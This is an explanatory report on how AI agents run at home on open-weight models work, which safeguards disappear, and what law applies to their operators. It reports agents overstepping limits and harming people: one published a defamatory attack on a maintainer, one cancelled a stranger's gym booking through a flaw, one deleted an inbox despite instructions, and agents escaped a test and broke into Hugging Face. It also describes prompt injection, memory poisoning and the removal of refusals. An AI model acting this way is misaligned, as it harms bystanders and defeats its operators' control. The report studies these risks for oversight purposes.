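# Oversight of autonomous AI agents that individuals run at home on open-weight models

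## How an agent runs at home and which safeguards disappear

An AI agent is software in which a language model works through a task in repeated steps. At each step, the model outputs an action, other software carries it out, and the result goes back to the model as input for the next step. A home-run agent is one that a private individual keeps online day and night on equipment they own or rent, usually with access to their email, files and messaging accounts. The operator is the person who sets up the agent, gives it access and can stop it.

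A company that supplies an AI agent can record what the agent does, block some requests and close a customer's account. Individuals can now run agents without such a company, because several developers publish open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and alter. The kind of light oversight that could suit these individuals depends on how their agents work and which of the company's powers remain when an agent runs at home.

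Interest in agents run at home grew with OpenClaw, a free program that the developer Peter Steinberger published in November 2025 under the name Clawdbot, according to the United Nations University. After Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, raised trademark concerns, Steinberger renamed it Moltbot and, a few days later, OpenClaw. Scientific American's *OpenClaw* reported that by the start of February 2026 the project had more than 116,000 stars, which users of the code-sharing site GitHub give to projects they like, and that many users were installing it on Mac minis they left on around the clock. That month Steinberger joined OpenAI and announced a plan to hand the project to an independent foundation (Willison, 2026). Some months later, *OpenClaw Struggles to Grow Up After Overnight Success* (Osawa and Drew) reported that volunteers were still managing it.

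The adoption figures are large and hard to interpret. ClawBeat, an automated news digest, reported in *Hermes Went From 6K to 243K Github Stars* (2026) that OpenClaw had roughly 389,000 GitHub stars in September 2026 and its rival Hermes Agent had 243,000. ClawBeat's *Peter Steinberger Almost Deleted OpenClaw. Then 4.7 Million People Downloaded It* (2026) reported 4.7 million downloads in a single week, but that isn't a count of users, because one person may install the program several times and automated systems download software repeatedly. Steinberger's own count, which The AI Corner published in August, is smaller and probably more informative. In eight months, over 18,000 people had reported a problem or proposed a change, and almost 3,000 had contributed code. It seems safe to assume that the number of users is several times the 18,000. Franzen's *OpenClaw 2.0 is here, ushering in the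 era of 'multiplayer' AI coding* (2026) observed from search data that public interest has fallen well below its March 2026 peak. None of these figures shows how many agents are running on a given day, or how many of them use an open-weight model instead of a company's.

### The parts and one working cycle

OpenClaw is an agent harness, the software around a model that turns the model's outputs into actions and feeds the outcomes back as inputs. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026) reserves the word "scaffold" for the added tools and memory, but in everyday use "harness" includes these too.

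The tutorial site freeCodeCamp describes the agent's parts in detail. A background process called the gateway connects to WhatsApp, Telegram, Slack and similar services, so the operator can message the agent as they would a colleague. Tools let the agent control a browser, run commands, and read and write files. A credentials folder holds passwords and access keys. The agent's memory is stored in plain text files, with one file for long-term facts about the operator and a separate log for each day. Another file describes the agent's personality and limits. Operators can add "skills", which are folders of written instructions for particular jobs, and a scheduler starts work at set times.

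One cycle, for a request to look up this month's phone bill, runs as follows.

1. A message from the operator wakes the agent. A timer can do the same.
2. The harness assembles the context: standing instructions, a short list of available skills, relevant memory and the recent conversation. The model has no access to anything outside this package until a tool fetches it.
3. The harness passes the context to the model, either over the internet to a company's servers or to a program on the same machine.
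4. The model outputs either a reply or a structured request for a tool, in this case to open the phone company's website.
5. The harness compares the request with its permission settings, runs the tool with the operator's credentials and adds the result to the context. Steps 3 to 5 repeat (log in, find the billing page, read the amount) until the model outputs a plain reply.
6. The harness sends the reply and saves a record. The amount goes into memory, so that next month's answer can include a comparison.

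Unlike a chatbot, an agent run this way wakes on a timer. According to OpenClaw's *Heartbeat migration*, a page of the project's documentation from November 2026, first-time setup creates a "Proactive check" that normally runs every 30 minutes. Unless the operator restricts the hours, the agent wakes 48 times a day without anyone prompting it. Hermes Agent also has scheduled wake-ups. According to *Session Heartbeats (/heartbeat)*, from its maker Nous Research, they fire only while the program is running, so switching off the computer stops them.

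Jin, Zhang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Security, Privacy, and Ethical Risks in OpenClaw* that an agent's memory can preserve an error, or an instruction that an outsider has planted, after the conversation ends, and that this can affect what the agent does later on another channel or for another user.

### Who supplies the model, and what they can do

An operator can change where the model comes from without changing the harness. freeCodeCamp's example configuration uses one company's models, with a strong Claude model for difficult work and a cheaper one as the fallback. Other operators rotate among companies, and harness developers make this easy. ZeroClaw, a harness for people's own hardware, connects to more than 70 model providers, according to OpenAlternative's *ZeroClaw*. An operator can also connect the harness to an open-weight model running on the same machine.

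| | One hosted model | Several hosted models in rotation | Open-weight model run locally |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who holds logs? | The company and the operator | Each company holds a fragment; only the operator holds the whole | The operator, who can delete them |
| Who can refuse a request? | The company, through the model's training and through filters on its servers | Each company for its own model, but the operator can try the next one | Nobody outside the home; trained refusals last as long as the operator leaves them in place |
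| Who can cut the agent off? | The company, by closing the account, and the operator | The operator; no single company can do it | The operator; outside businesses can block accounts or the connection but cannot stop the model |
| Who can update the model? | The company, for all customers at once | Each company for its own model | The operator; the developer can only offer a new version |

A company that hosts the model receives the operator's questions, the emails the agent has opened and the output of the commands it has run, because the harness feeds every tool result back into the context. This gives an investigator a fairly complete record, but the operator loses considerable privacy, which is why freeCodeCamp recommends a local model for medical records and full account numbers. Operators often choose a local set-up specifically to avoid an outside log, and that is a legitimate reason.

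Rotating between models weakens a company's control over the agent but doesn't remove it. A harness with fallbacks switches to the next model when the first is unavailable, and it would probably treat a closed account much like an outage. If the last model on the list runs locally, the agent can keep working after every company has closed the operator's account. Many real set-ups probably combine hosted and local models. OpenClaw's documentation from April 2026 suggested using a very small local model for routine wake-ups, purely to save money.

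When an agent runs entirely locally, outsiders see only its effects. Email providers, banks and websites still record what arrives from the operator's accounts, but they may be unable to tell whether a person or a program sent it.

Software updates, like model updates, take effect only on machines whose owners install them. OpenClaw's August 2026 release, for example, limits an operator's "always allow" approval of a command to the folder where the operator gave it, and cancels older, broader approvals.

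### Why nobody can recall released weights

A model's weights are the billions of numbers that training produces, stored in ordinary files. Running the model means doing arithmetic with those numbers, which requires no contact with the developer. A developer who regrets a release can delete the download page and change the licence for future versions, but existing copies keep working, and anyone who has one can pass it on. A company that finds a dangerous flaw in a hosted model can withdraw it everywhere the same day, but if the model is open-weight, the company can only publish a warning and a better version and cannot make users switch.

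Refusals can also be removed. A model declines certain requests because its developer trained it to, and that training is stored in the weights the operator has downloaded. Anyone who has the weights can train the model further to weaken or remove its refusals. An operator who lacks the skill to do this can use an altered copy that someone else has published. Companies that host models also run filters on their own servers, and those filters do not come with the download.

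Removing refusals changes what a model will attempt but adds little to what it can do. Its abilities depend mostly on its size and original training, and home hardware limits the size of model a person can run.

### What fits on home hardware in late 2026

A model must fit in a machine's memory to run at a useful speed. Its size in bytes is the number of parameters times the bits per parameter, divided by eight. A model with 27 billion parameters takes 54 gigabytes at 16 bits per parameter, too much for a 24-gigabyte graphics card. Compressed to 4 bits, it takes 13.5 gigabytes, which leaves room for the context. NVIDIA's *Install a local-first AI agent* recommends Qwen3.6-27B for cards with 24 gigabytes or more, and the slightly larger Qwen3.6-35B-A3B for machines with a lot of memory.

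The largest open-weight models do not fit on ordinary home machines. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026) reported that Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, has 2.8 trillion parameters and was by far the largest of these models when it appeared in July 2026. Even at 4 bits per parameter, it would take 1,400 gigabytes. Much smaller models also need more than an ordinary home machine. According to Hardware Corner's *OpenClaw (local)*, an operator running a model above around 190 billion parameters needs several professional graphics cards or something like an Apple desktop with 512 gigabytes of memory.

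People who want these models therefore often run them on rented servers, which again involves an outside business. A firm that rents out a bare machine knows who pays and can switch the machine off, but it does not normally see the prompts. A firm that runs the model for the customer receives every prompt and is in effect a hosted provider. In both cases the agent's operator can take the same weights to a competitor, so a cut-off is more likely to interrupt the agent than to stop it permanently.

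OpenClaw's developers are less encouraging about home hardware than NVIDIA, which sells it. Their *Local models* advises spending about $30,000 for a comfortable agent and describes a single 24-gigabyte card as adequate only for lighter prompts, with longer waits. It also warns that small or heavily compressed models are easier to trick through prompt injection, in which an email or web page contains text that the model treats as an instruction. An operator who runs an agent locally on a modest budget therefore loses a model provider's supervision while using a model that is easier to trick.

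Hosted models are cheap by comparison. freeCodeCamp reports that heavy use of a Claude Sonnet model costs $3 to $5 a day, moderate use $1 to $2, and light work on a smaller model well under $1. At $5 a day, $30,000 would cover more than 16 years of heavy use. Cost alone therefore seems a poor reason to buy large hardware, though the calculation is different for someone who already owns a gaming computer. Once someone has the hardware, running the agent for another hour costs only electricity. With a hosted model, each timer wake-up that resends the full conversation can use about 100,000 tokens (the word fragments by which companies bill), or 4.8 million a day at the default interval. Operators of local agents don't pay for tokens, so they have less reason to turn the agent off.

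How much capability the operator gives up depends on which open-weight models one compares. The best open-weight models of any size have trailed the best closed models by an average of four months since January 2026, according to *The Epoch Brief* (2026). That figure comes from an index that the research group Epoch AI compiles from many tests, and the gap had widened slightly since October 2025. In *How far behind is open-source AI?*, yaroslavvb (2026) found a similar lag in June on a different index. The open-weight GLM-5.2 scored 51, level with a closed model from 3.4 months earlier, while the leading closed model scored 60. The difference may matter less for practical work than the scores suggest. In *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) judged GLM 5.3 and Kimi K3 capable of many of the coding and agent tasks that made Anthropic's models a commercial success.

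These comparisons concern models that mostly need a server. In August 2025, Epoch AI estimated that models able to run on a single gaming graphics card costing under $2,500 were 6 to 12 months behind the best models. It cautioned that the real lag may be longer because developers are more likely to tune small models to particular tests. The estimate is old for this field, but if it still holds, a good home computer in December 2026 can run models that score about as well on tests as the best hosted models from the first half of the year, when OpenClaw first became popular.

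### Degrees of supervision

Where the model runs does not determine how closely the user supervises the agent. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, an essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute, sorts agents into five levels of autonomy by the user's role. At the lowest level, the user directs the work and the agent helps on request. At the second, the two share planning and execution. At the third, the agent leads and consults the user for advice. At the fourth, the user only approves consequential actions or clears obstacles. At the highest, the user can only read the activity log and press an emergency off-switch.

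OpenClaw's settings for running commands cover much of this range. "Deny" blocks all commands on the host machine. "Allowlist" permits only commands on a list, and "ask" requests approval for any others. Under "auto", an automatic reviewer can approve a command, reject it or refer it to the operator. "Full" runs commands without ordinary approval prompts. According to OpenClaw's *Exec approvals*, the default on the operator's own machine is full access with prompts off, but *Permission modes* recommends "auto" for coding agents. Franzen likewise found that version 2.0 as a whole has stronger safeguards that are not necessarily on by default.

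Hosted agents can also run without approvals. Anthropic's browser agent has a "skip all approvals" mode, but unlike the developer of an open-weight model run at home, Anthropic can still close the user's account.

A permission setting in the harness can block a command whatever the model outputs, whereas a written instruction is only part of the context the model reads and may not stop it. freeCodeCamp advises operators to write rules such as never paying without confirmation into the agent's instruction files, and is too optimistic in describing these as operational constraints. Summer Yue, a safety director at Meta, had told an OpenClaw agent to confirm before acting, but it began deleting the contents of Yue's inbox anyway. Yue could not stop it by phone and had to run to the computer (Krebs on Security, 2026).

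Approving actions takes time, which pushes operators to require less approval. If OpenClaw needs an answer and cannot reach anyone, it blocks the command by default, so an agent in "ask" mode may sit idle all night. Operators who do answer every prompt may stop reading them, a problem that *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* calls rubber-stamping. The alternative is unattended operation, in which no one reviews the agent's actions before they take effect. This can last minutes or days. One early user, the developer AJ Stuyvenberg, had an agent handle emails with car dealers over several days and got $4,200 off the price.

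The essay treats an agent's level of autonomy as its developer's choice and proposes that an independent body certify the highest level at which the agent may run. The certificate would need renewal whenever the agent's tools or surroundings changed. A home operator can change the level with one line in a settings file and add a new capability by copying a folder.

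## What has gone wrong with agents run by individuals

Agents run by individuals can cause harm in four main ways. The first is neglect, where a well-meaning operator gives the agent too much access or too little attention. The second is takeover, where an outsider gains control of the agent through a security flaw or a planted instruction. The third is deliberate misuse, where the operator uses the agent to do harm. The fourth is abandonment, where the operator loses interest and leaves the agent running. These problems need different remedies, since advice on safe settings may help a careless operator but won't stop someone who intends harm.

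The public record from 2026 contains two cases described in detail, some shorter reports, and a larger body of scans and studies that count security weaknesses. It covers neglect and takeover much better than misuse or abandonment.

### The MJ Rathbun case

Scott Shambaugh is a volunteer maintainer of matplotlib, a Python library for drawing charts that is downloaded about 130 million times a month. In February 2026, a GitHub account named MJ Rathbun submitted a small change meant to make the library faster. Shambaugh saw that the account belonged to an AI agent and closed the request. In *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, Shambaugh explains that the project accepts new code only if a human who understands it takes part. The change also addressed an issue that the maintainers had set aside for beginners. Shambaugh later wrote that describing the issue had taken longer than fixing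 it would have, because it was meant to teach newcomers. The maintainers eventually decided that the speed gain was too fragile to accept from anyone.

The agent then searched for information about Shambaugh and published an attack of about 1,100 words on its own website. The post blamed the rejection on prejudice, insecurity and fear of competition, and presented invented details as facts. According to Willison, the agent also linked to the post in the matplotlib discussion, with the comment "Judge the code, not the coder". It later published an apology but left the attack online and kept submitting code to other projects.

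The damage was to Shambaugh's reputation and time. About a quarter of the comments Shambaugh saw sided with the agent, mostly where people had followed a link straight to its post. The news site Ars Technica then covered the affair but had to withdraw its article because it contained quotations that an AI tool had made up and attributed to Shambaugh. Shambaugh was unusually well prepared, having experimented with similar agents and having time to publish a reply the same day.

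With a reader's help, Shambaugh reconstructed the account's activity from GitHub data and published the results in a follow-up on The Shamblog. The account was active continuously for 59 hours, from a Tuesday evening to a Friday morning, at regular intervals day and night. The attack appeared eight hours in. Software almost certainly produced the activity, because no person works at regular intervals for 59 hours. The pattern is weaker evidence about who chose to attack Shambaugh, because an operator could have sent the agent a message at any point.

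The operator eventually contacted Shambaugh anonymously. Their account appears in *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* (2026), as copied in the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of AI failures. They described the project as a social experiment to see whether an agent could contribute to scientific software. They ran OpenClaw on a virtual machine, a simulated computer that kept the agent away from their personal files, and gave the agent its own accounts. They switched among models from several providers, so no single company could see everything the agent did. Scheduled reminders prompted the agent to look for projects, fix bugs and reply to comments. It also kept a blog so the operator could follow its work without receiving messages.

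The operator described their supervision as "five to ten word replies". When the agent reported a comment on its code, they usually told it to respond without asking them. They said they had neither ordered the attack nor read it before the agent published it. They also said that when the agent reported the angry reaction, they told it only to "act more professional". The operator had taken some care over security, but the virtual machine protected only the operator, not the people the agent wrote about.

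The agent's personality file, called SOUL.md, described it as a "scientific programming God" and told it to hold strong opinions, champion free speech and not back down when it was right. The file prohibited leaking private information and being "an asshole", and allowed everything else. It did not call for attacks on people or contain a jailbreak (wording designed to defeat a model's trained refusals). The default version of the file invites the agent to edit it, and the operator did not know when the lines about free speech and not backing down had appeared, so it is unclear how much of this personality the operator wrote.

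Shambaugh put the odds at 75% that the agent wrote and published the attack without the operator's instruction or approval, 20% that the operator directed or approved it, and 5% that a human was posing as an AI. The speed of the research and writing supports the first explanation, as do the style, which was quite unlike the operator's misspelt prose, and the fact that the agent attacked nobody else. But nobody can verify the anonymous operator's story, and the only logs are of the agent's activity on GitHub. The 5% reflects how often people pretend to be agents. Shambaugh cites an early Tsinghua University study that estimated that humans posing as bots produced 54% of the activity on Moltbook, a social network for agents.

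These odds are Shambaugh's own judgement, though he has probably examined the evidence more closely than anyone else. Other observers were more cautious. Willison thought an OpenClaw agent might well do this unprompted, but pointed out that an operator could easily tell it to. 404 Media used the affair to argue that people were overhyping and misrepresenting such agents.

The agent stayed on for six days after the attack, and the operator did not explain why. Shambaugh suspects the operator was too interested in the experiment to end it. The account went quiet after Shambaugh asked the operator to shut the agent down. Until the operator came forward, Shambaugh could reach them only by publishing appeals for whoever owned the agent to check on it.

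If Shambaugh's preferred explanation is right, this was fairly serious neglect, because the operator knew about the harm and left the agent running. If the operator directed the attack, it was deliberate misuse. The case does not fit abandonment well, because the operator was still reading and replying to the agent's reports.

### The gym-booking case

On 10 August 2026, Australia's ABC News reported that a man it called Andrew had asked his OpenClaw agent to book his morning gym classes. The agent got around the booking limits and reserved classes months ahead, according to Information Age, the Australian Computer Society's magazine. Andrew then asked whether it could also move him up the waiting list for a class.

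The gym's booking software let other programs make and cancel bookings without checking whether the person cancelling a booking owned it. The agent tested this on the customer at the top of the list, and the cancellation went through. Sharma (2026), in *AI agent hacks gym booking system*, reports that this moved Andrew from fourth place to third. The customer who lost their place had no connection with Andrew or his agent. When Andrew told the agent to reverse the change, it said it could not add the customer back. He later had the agent report the flaw to the software supplier.

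Andrew had asked whether the agent could move him up, and the agent tested this by moving him up. A careful human might have found the same flaw and reported it without using it on a real customer. Axios' *Tenacious AI agents expose dark side of machine autonomy* (2026) groups the incident with cases from company tests in which people set the goal and agents found harmful ways to reach it. Niusha Shafiabady, a professor of information technology, told Information Age the greater risk was the fragile booking system, since the AI had only found an existing flaw faster than a person would have. Shafiabady seems right about the flaw, but it harmed nobody until the agent used it.

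The Australian Signals Directorate (ASD, 2026), a government agency responsible for cyber security, published a statement the next day. It advised individuals to use agents only for low-risk tasks, avoid giving them broad access, and review and approve their actions, particularly where other people or outside services are involved. Approval might have prevented the harm here, but only if Andrew had been asked, in plain words, to approve cancelling a stranger's booking. He could easily have approved a line of code without realising what it would do.

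The story warrants caution because the public account depends largely on what Andrew showed ABC News, and he works for a company that sells AI products, which made many readers suspicious. ASD treated the report as a real example of known risks, but its statement does not describe any investigation by ASD.

The agent ran on Claude, a hosted model. Willison identified the version as Opus 4.6, but Steinberger, OpenClaw's creator, told Information Age that the reports had not specified which version it was. Steinberger added that the latest models from the leading companies usually refuse such actions. Here the model's training did not prevent the harm, and closing Andrew's account afterwards would not have restored the customer's place.

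The gym case is a mild form of neglect. Andrew made an ordinary request and tried to undo the harm, but he had let the agent act on a live system without asking first. Summer Yue's emptied inbox belongs in the same category, as does the case of Chris Boyd, a software engineer in North Carolina. Boyd had used OpenClaw without trouble to prepare a daily news digest. After he gave it access to iMessage, it sent him and his wife more than 500 messages and also messaged random contacts, according to The Star's *OpenClaw user says AI went rogue, highlighting risks of agents* (2026). Yue and Boyd suffered most of the harm themselves, whereas the gym customer and Shambaugh had never agreed to deal with an agent.

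### Agents that outsiders can reach

An operator controls OpenClaw partly through a web page that the gateway serves. If the gateway accepts connections from the internet, anyone who finds its address can try to use that page. Security companies look for such installations by contacting large numbers of internet addresses and recording which respond like OpenClaw.

Four OpenClaw counts from early 2026 differ greatly. Censys, an internet-scanning company, searched for the title of the control page (*OpenClaw in the Wild*). SiliconANGLE (2026) reported a scan by SecurityScorecard, which rates companies' security. Etay Maor of Cato Networks ran a live search of Censys data during an interview summarised by Claw Times. CyberDesserts' *What Censys's OpenClaw Count Reveals That February's Headlines Did Not* (2026) gave a Censys count of machines that had answered a probe that same day.

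| Date in 2026 | Exposed installations | How they were counted | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 31 January | 21,639 | Search for the page titles used under OpenClaw's two earlier names | Censys |
| Early February | 28,663 internet addresses | Scan for control pages in 76 countries | SiliconANGLE |
| Late March | About 500,000 | Live database search during an interview | Claw Times |
| 31 March | 63,070 | Probes that identified the program and got an answer | CyberDesserts |

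The most widely repeated figure is 500,000. *ASTELD* (2026), a paper that proposes a way of classifying agents, repeats it, along with an estimate that just over 15,000 installations were directly exploitable. But 500,000 is about eight times the 63,070 machines confirmed to be live at the end of the same month. Maor's search also suggested a near doubling within a week, while CyberDesserts reported that exposure had fallen sharply since February. The lower figure is probably closer to the truth, because a database search can include old records and false matches.

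These counts do not measure how many agents people run at home. Home routers normally block incoming connections, so the scans usually miss agents on home computers. Most of the machines in the 31 March count also accepted remote administration, and about half ran web servers, which suggests that many were rented servers. Some will belong to businesses. The scans also do not show which model an agent uses.

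Exposure alone does not show that harm occurred. SecurityScorecard judged 12,812 OpenClaw installations vulnerable to remote code execution, which lets an outsider run commands on the machine. It linked 549 to earlier breaches, but this does not prove that anyone broke in through OpenClaw. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (2026), a survey of research on agent safety, reports over 900 gateways that required no login and leaked access keys and conversation histories.

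Researchers disagree about who is to blame for the exposure of OpenClaw installations. Techzine, reporting SecurityScorecard's findings, wrote that OpenClaw accepted connections from any network by default. Censys wrote that by default it accepted connections only from the machine it ran on. *ASTELD* attributes the exposure to faulty container settings, cloud hosting and users' own choices. The answer may depend on the version or installation method. The cause matters for oversight because the developer can correct a bad default for every new installation at once, while operators' bad choices have to be corrected individually.

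Attackers can take over an agent even if its operator keeps it off the public internet. Digital Watch's *ClawJacked flaw let attackers hijack AI agents through the browser* describes a flaw, since patched, that let a malicious website seize control of an agent on the operator's computer. The operator only had to open the page. Operators can also lose control through somebody else's mistake. Within days of Moltbook's launch in January 2026, a badly configured database exposed the records of more than 32,000 registered agents, including access keys and private messages, according to *Towards trustworthy agentic AI*.

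*A Security Analysis of the OpenClaw AI Agent Framework* (2026) counted 470 security advisories between 31 January and 15 April. The first 73 came from a coordinated audit, another 150 came in the second half of February, and 247 came between March and mid-April. The increase is partly due to more people looking for flaws and a better process for reporting them, so it is not evidence that OpenClaw was becoming less safe.

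*Then there is prompt injection, a malicious email* (2026), a field study from October, analysed 162 Reddit posts and 180 GitHub issues about OpenClaw and found 521 instances of problems that it matched to a standard catalogue of software weaknesses. Problems with access, such as overly broad permissions, made up 35.3%, exposure of information or systems 18.4%, and injection 16.7%. Because people choose what to post, these percentages don't show how common each problem is among all users. They do suggest that neglect and takeover overlap, because permissions that an operator sets too broadly also let an intruder do more.

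In *Your Agent, Their Asset*, Wang, Tu and colleagues (2026) tested takeovers by running 12 attack scenarios against a live OpenClaw installation, using four hosted models in turn: Claude Sonnet 4.5, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4. The attacks corrupted what the agent keeps between sessions, which the study divides into capabilities, identity and knowledge. Wang and colleagues concluded that the vulnerabilities are inherent in the agent's architecture. If so, agents with open-weight models should also be vulnerable, although the study did not test any.

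### Exposed servers running open-weight models

The best measurement specific to open-weight models concerns Ollama, a free program for running them on one's own computer. Ollama normally accepts connections only from the computer it runs on, but changing one setting opens it to the internet. *Silent Brothers*, by researchers from Censys and the security company SentinelOne's SentinelLABS team, describes 293 days of scanning for servers opened this way. The Hacker News (2026) covered the results in January, so the data mostly describe 2025, before OpenClaw became popular.

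The scans found 175,108 different hosts in 130 countries, with a little over 30% of them in China. The total overstates how many were running at once. The researchers saw 36% of the hosts only once, while a steadier group of about 23,000 hosts (13%) accounted for nearly 76% of all observations.

More than 48% of the hosts advertised tool calling, which means that the model can produce the structured requests an agent harness carries out. Ollama does not carry out these requests itself, so a host that advertises tool calling may have no harness, email account or files connected to it. SentinelOne is therefore probably reading too much into the figure when it treats it as a sign that many of the systems can run code or reach other services. The survey shows that many people left model servers open to strangers, but it does not show that half of them were running agents.

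The number of servers in homes is also hard to determine. By network type, 56% were on fixed-line telecom networks, which include home internet connections. Under a broader classification, 32% were on telecom and residential networks, the same share as at the largest cloud companies. The researchers could not classify 16% to 19% of the hosts, depending on the method.

A stranger who finds an open server can use it to write spam or phishing messages while the owner pays for the electricity. If the server also has working tools, the stranger may be able to send traffic through the owner's home connection, which websites tend to trust more than a data centre's. SentinelOne presents these as risks of exposure, and the survey did not measure how often either had happened.

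### Deliberate misuse and abandonment

There is less evidence about people who use their own agents to do harm. iTnews' *How one hacker used AI agents and a few thousand dollars* reported in October 2026 that one person had broken into scores of websites. The targets included online shops in Australia, Canada, Japan and the United States. This is the clearest example of deliberate misuse by an individual, and the low cost is worrying. It is weaker evidence about agents left running at home, because a hacker can direct an agent closely throughout an attack.

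The Ollama survey, which covered hosts running open-weight models, found at least 201 that used standard instructions telling the model to ignore its safety limits, about 0.1% of the total. The true number must be higher, because the scan covered only instructions that servers revealed. But even an accurate count would be weak evidence of misuse, since people remove a model's refusals for many reasons, including fiction and security research.

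Shambaugh's main worry about misuse is that one person with a hundred agents could research and defame thousands of people, where previously they might have managed a few. The Rathbun case makes this plausible, since a single agent found its material and published the attack within hours, but it doesn't show that anyone has done this on that scale.

Abandonment is the least well documented of the four. Shambaugh describes people who start an agent and come back a week later to see what it has done, but in none of the detailed cases had the operator forgotten about the agent. The scans offer only indirect evidence. SecurityScorecard found that most exposed installations ran outdated versions of OpenClaw, as one would expect of abandoned machines. But the fixes were less than two weeks old when the results appeared, and many attentive people take longer than that to update their software.

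The risk is still worth taking seriously for agents that run on open-weight models. An abandoned agent that uses a hosted model will eventually stop when a payment to the company fails, but one on a home computer can keep running as long as it has power and a connection. Its software would grow out of date, and nobody would be reading its messages.

### How far the evidence applies to open-weight agents

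Neither of the two detailed cases is known to involve an open-weight model. The gym agent ran on Claude, and Rathbun's operator switched among several providers' models and did not say which one wrote the attack. Wang and colleagues tested only hosted models. The Ollama survey covered open-weight models, but it counted servers and did not observe what agents did.

Much of the evidence about neglect probably also applies to agents on home-run models, because the failures came from broad permissions and thin supervision, which do not depend on where the model runs. Takeover may be a greater problem for home operators, since OpenClaw's documentation warns that small models are easier to trick, but a weaker model is also less likely to discover a flaw like the one in the gym's software. That advantage may not last, because models that fit on home computers have quickly followed the best hosted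 ones.

The lack of cases is also weak evidence that agents running on open-weight models are safer. The public knows about Rathbun because the victim had technical skills and wrote well, and about the gym because Andrew spoke to a journalist. A similar incident with a fully local agent could easily go unnoticed, because no company would have a record of it and the victim might not realise that an agent was responsible.

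## What the law already asks of the person running an agent

A person whose agent harms someone is already subject to general laws on hacking, negligence, defamation and contract, most of which long predate AI agents. These laws differ mainly in what a claimant or prosecutor must prove about the operator's state of mind. That matters for agents run at home because the operators in the best-documented cases of 2026 were inattentive but, as far as anyone can tell, meant no harm.

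### Who "accesses" a website when an agent visits it

The main US hacking statute, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), makes it a crime to intentionally access a computer without authorisation and lets victims sue. In August 2026 the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states, became the first appeals court to apply the CFAA to an AI agent, according to Wilson Sonsini's *Ninth Circuit Addresses CFAA and Agentic AI Tools in Groundbreaking Decision* (2026).

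Amazon v. Perplexity concerned the Assistant in Perplexity's Comet browser, which can shop on Amazon through a customer's password-protected account. Amazon told Perplexity to keep the Assistant off its site and tried to block it. Techdirt's *Ninth Circuit* (2026) recounts that Perplexity got around the block by leaving out the line of text that would have identified the software. In March a district court ordered Perplexity to keep the Assistant off Amazon's site, but the Ninth Circuit lifted that order on 4 August.

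The judges read "whoever" in the statute to mean a person. However advanced the Assistant is, they wrote, "it is a tool, not a person for statutory purposes" (quoted in McCarthy, *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*, 2026). They read "access" as entering a computer system, and found that Perplexity had not entered Amazon's. Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026) explains that the Assistant takes screenshots on the customer's machine and sends them to Perplexity's servers, which return instructions for the browser to follow. Everything that reached Amazon came from the customer's computer, so the customer had accessed Amazon, with the Assistant's help.

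The court was deciding whether a company was liable, but its reasoning also applies to the home operator. When the model, the harness and the browser all run on one person's machine, no company could have done the accessing. The digital-rights group EFF, which filed a brief in the case, welcomed the idea that users operate the tool. For someone running an open-weight model, that idea means they are the only one who could be liable under this statute.

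Sending an agent to a site that bans agents is not necessarily a crime. The judges worried that Amazon's theory would expose ordinary users to prosecution, and they applied the rule of lenity, under which courts read an unclear criminal statute in the defendant's favour. But they ruled only on a preliminary order, and only under the federal statute and its Californian equivalent. Cooley notes that the result could differ for a more autonomous agent. Claims in tort (the law of civil wrongs, such as negligence) remain open, and a footnote preserves Amazon's right to control its users through its terms of service.

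The law professor Eric Goldman, commenting alongside McCarthy's analysis, asks whether Amazon could now pursue those users. He worries that people could face serious legal risk just for not checking each site's terms, but accepts that site owners need some way to keep hostile software out. Amazon raised the second point when it asked the court to reconsider, arguing that the ruling had weakened site owners' control over "potentially destructive AI agents", according to MediaPost's *Amazon Presses Perplexity Shopping Agent Ban*. The court refused on 10 September, as MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026) reported, so the August ruling stands.

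### When nobody chose the break-in

An operator who tells an agent to break into a website is in the same legal position as someone who does it by hand. The case is harder when the operator sets a harmless task and the agent breaks in to complete it. This happened on a large scale in July 2026, when OpenAI agents escaped from a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, although nobody at OpenAI had told them to. The incident led to a Senate hearing and to much of the legislation discussed below.

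The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA) is hard to apply to a person whose agent breaks into a computer, because it requires that the person act "intentionally". *The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks* (Johnson, 2026) cites Justice Department guidance that prosecutors must be ready to prove the defendant knew, at the time, the facts that made the access unauthorised. Someone who was asleep when the agent found a stolen password did not know those facts. Leonard Bailey, a former head of the department's cybersecurity unit, told Johnson he would not look to the CFAA as it stands for such incidents.

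People who think existing law is enough often cite Robert Morris, whose self-copying program disabled part of the early internet in 1988. Techdirt notes that Morris did this by accident and was still convicted. But the appeals court upheld his conviction in 1991 because he had meant the program to enter other people's computers, even if he had not meant to damage them. Someone who asks an agent to book a gym session has intended neither, and the precedent covers unintended damage but not unintended access.

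Elimu Kajunju, a lawyer Johnson interviewed, offers a better argument for closing the gap. He says only the first company whose agent broke in could honestly claim it had no idea this was possible, and after several incidents a repeat is at least "knowing". This argument has some force against a company that tests dangerous capabilities every week. It is weaker against a private individual, who may know that agents sometimes hack without knowing that their own agent is hacking a particular website. It would apply to an operator whose own agent had broken into a system before. US courts also treat deliberate avoidance of the truth as knowledge, so an operator who suspects a break-in and refuses to open the log would still be treated as knowing about it, though forgetting to look is not deliberate avoidance.

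The same gap exists outside the United States. Britain's Computer Misuse Act 1990 requires that the offender knew the access was unauthorised, and the European Union's 2013 directive on attacks against information systems requires member states to criminalise unauthorised access only when it is intentional.

### Carelessness, defamation and contracts

An operator can be negligent without intending harm. The claimant must show that the operator owed them a duty of care, failed to take reasonable care, and thereby caused a kind of harm the law compensates. An employer normally pays for wrongs that employees commit at work, but that rule is based on the employee being a person. If an agent is a tool, a court would more naturally ask how carefully the operator used it: what access they gave it, which approvals they switched off and how often they checked on it.

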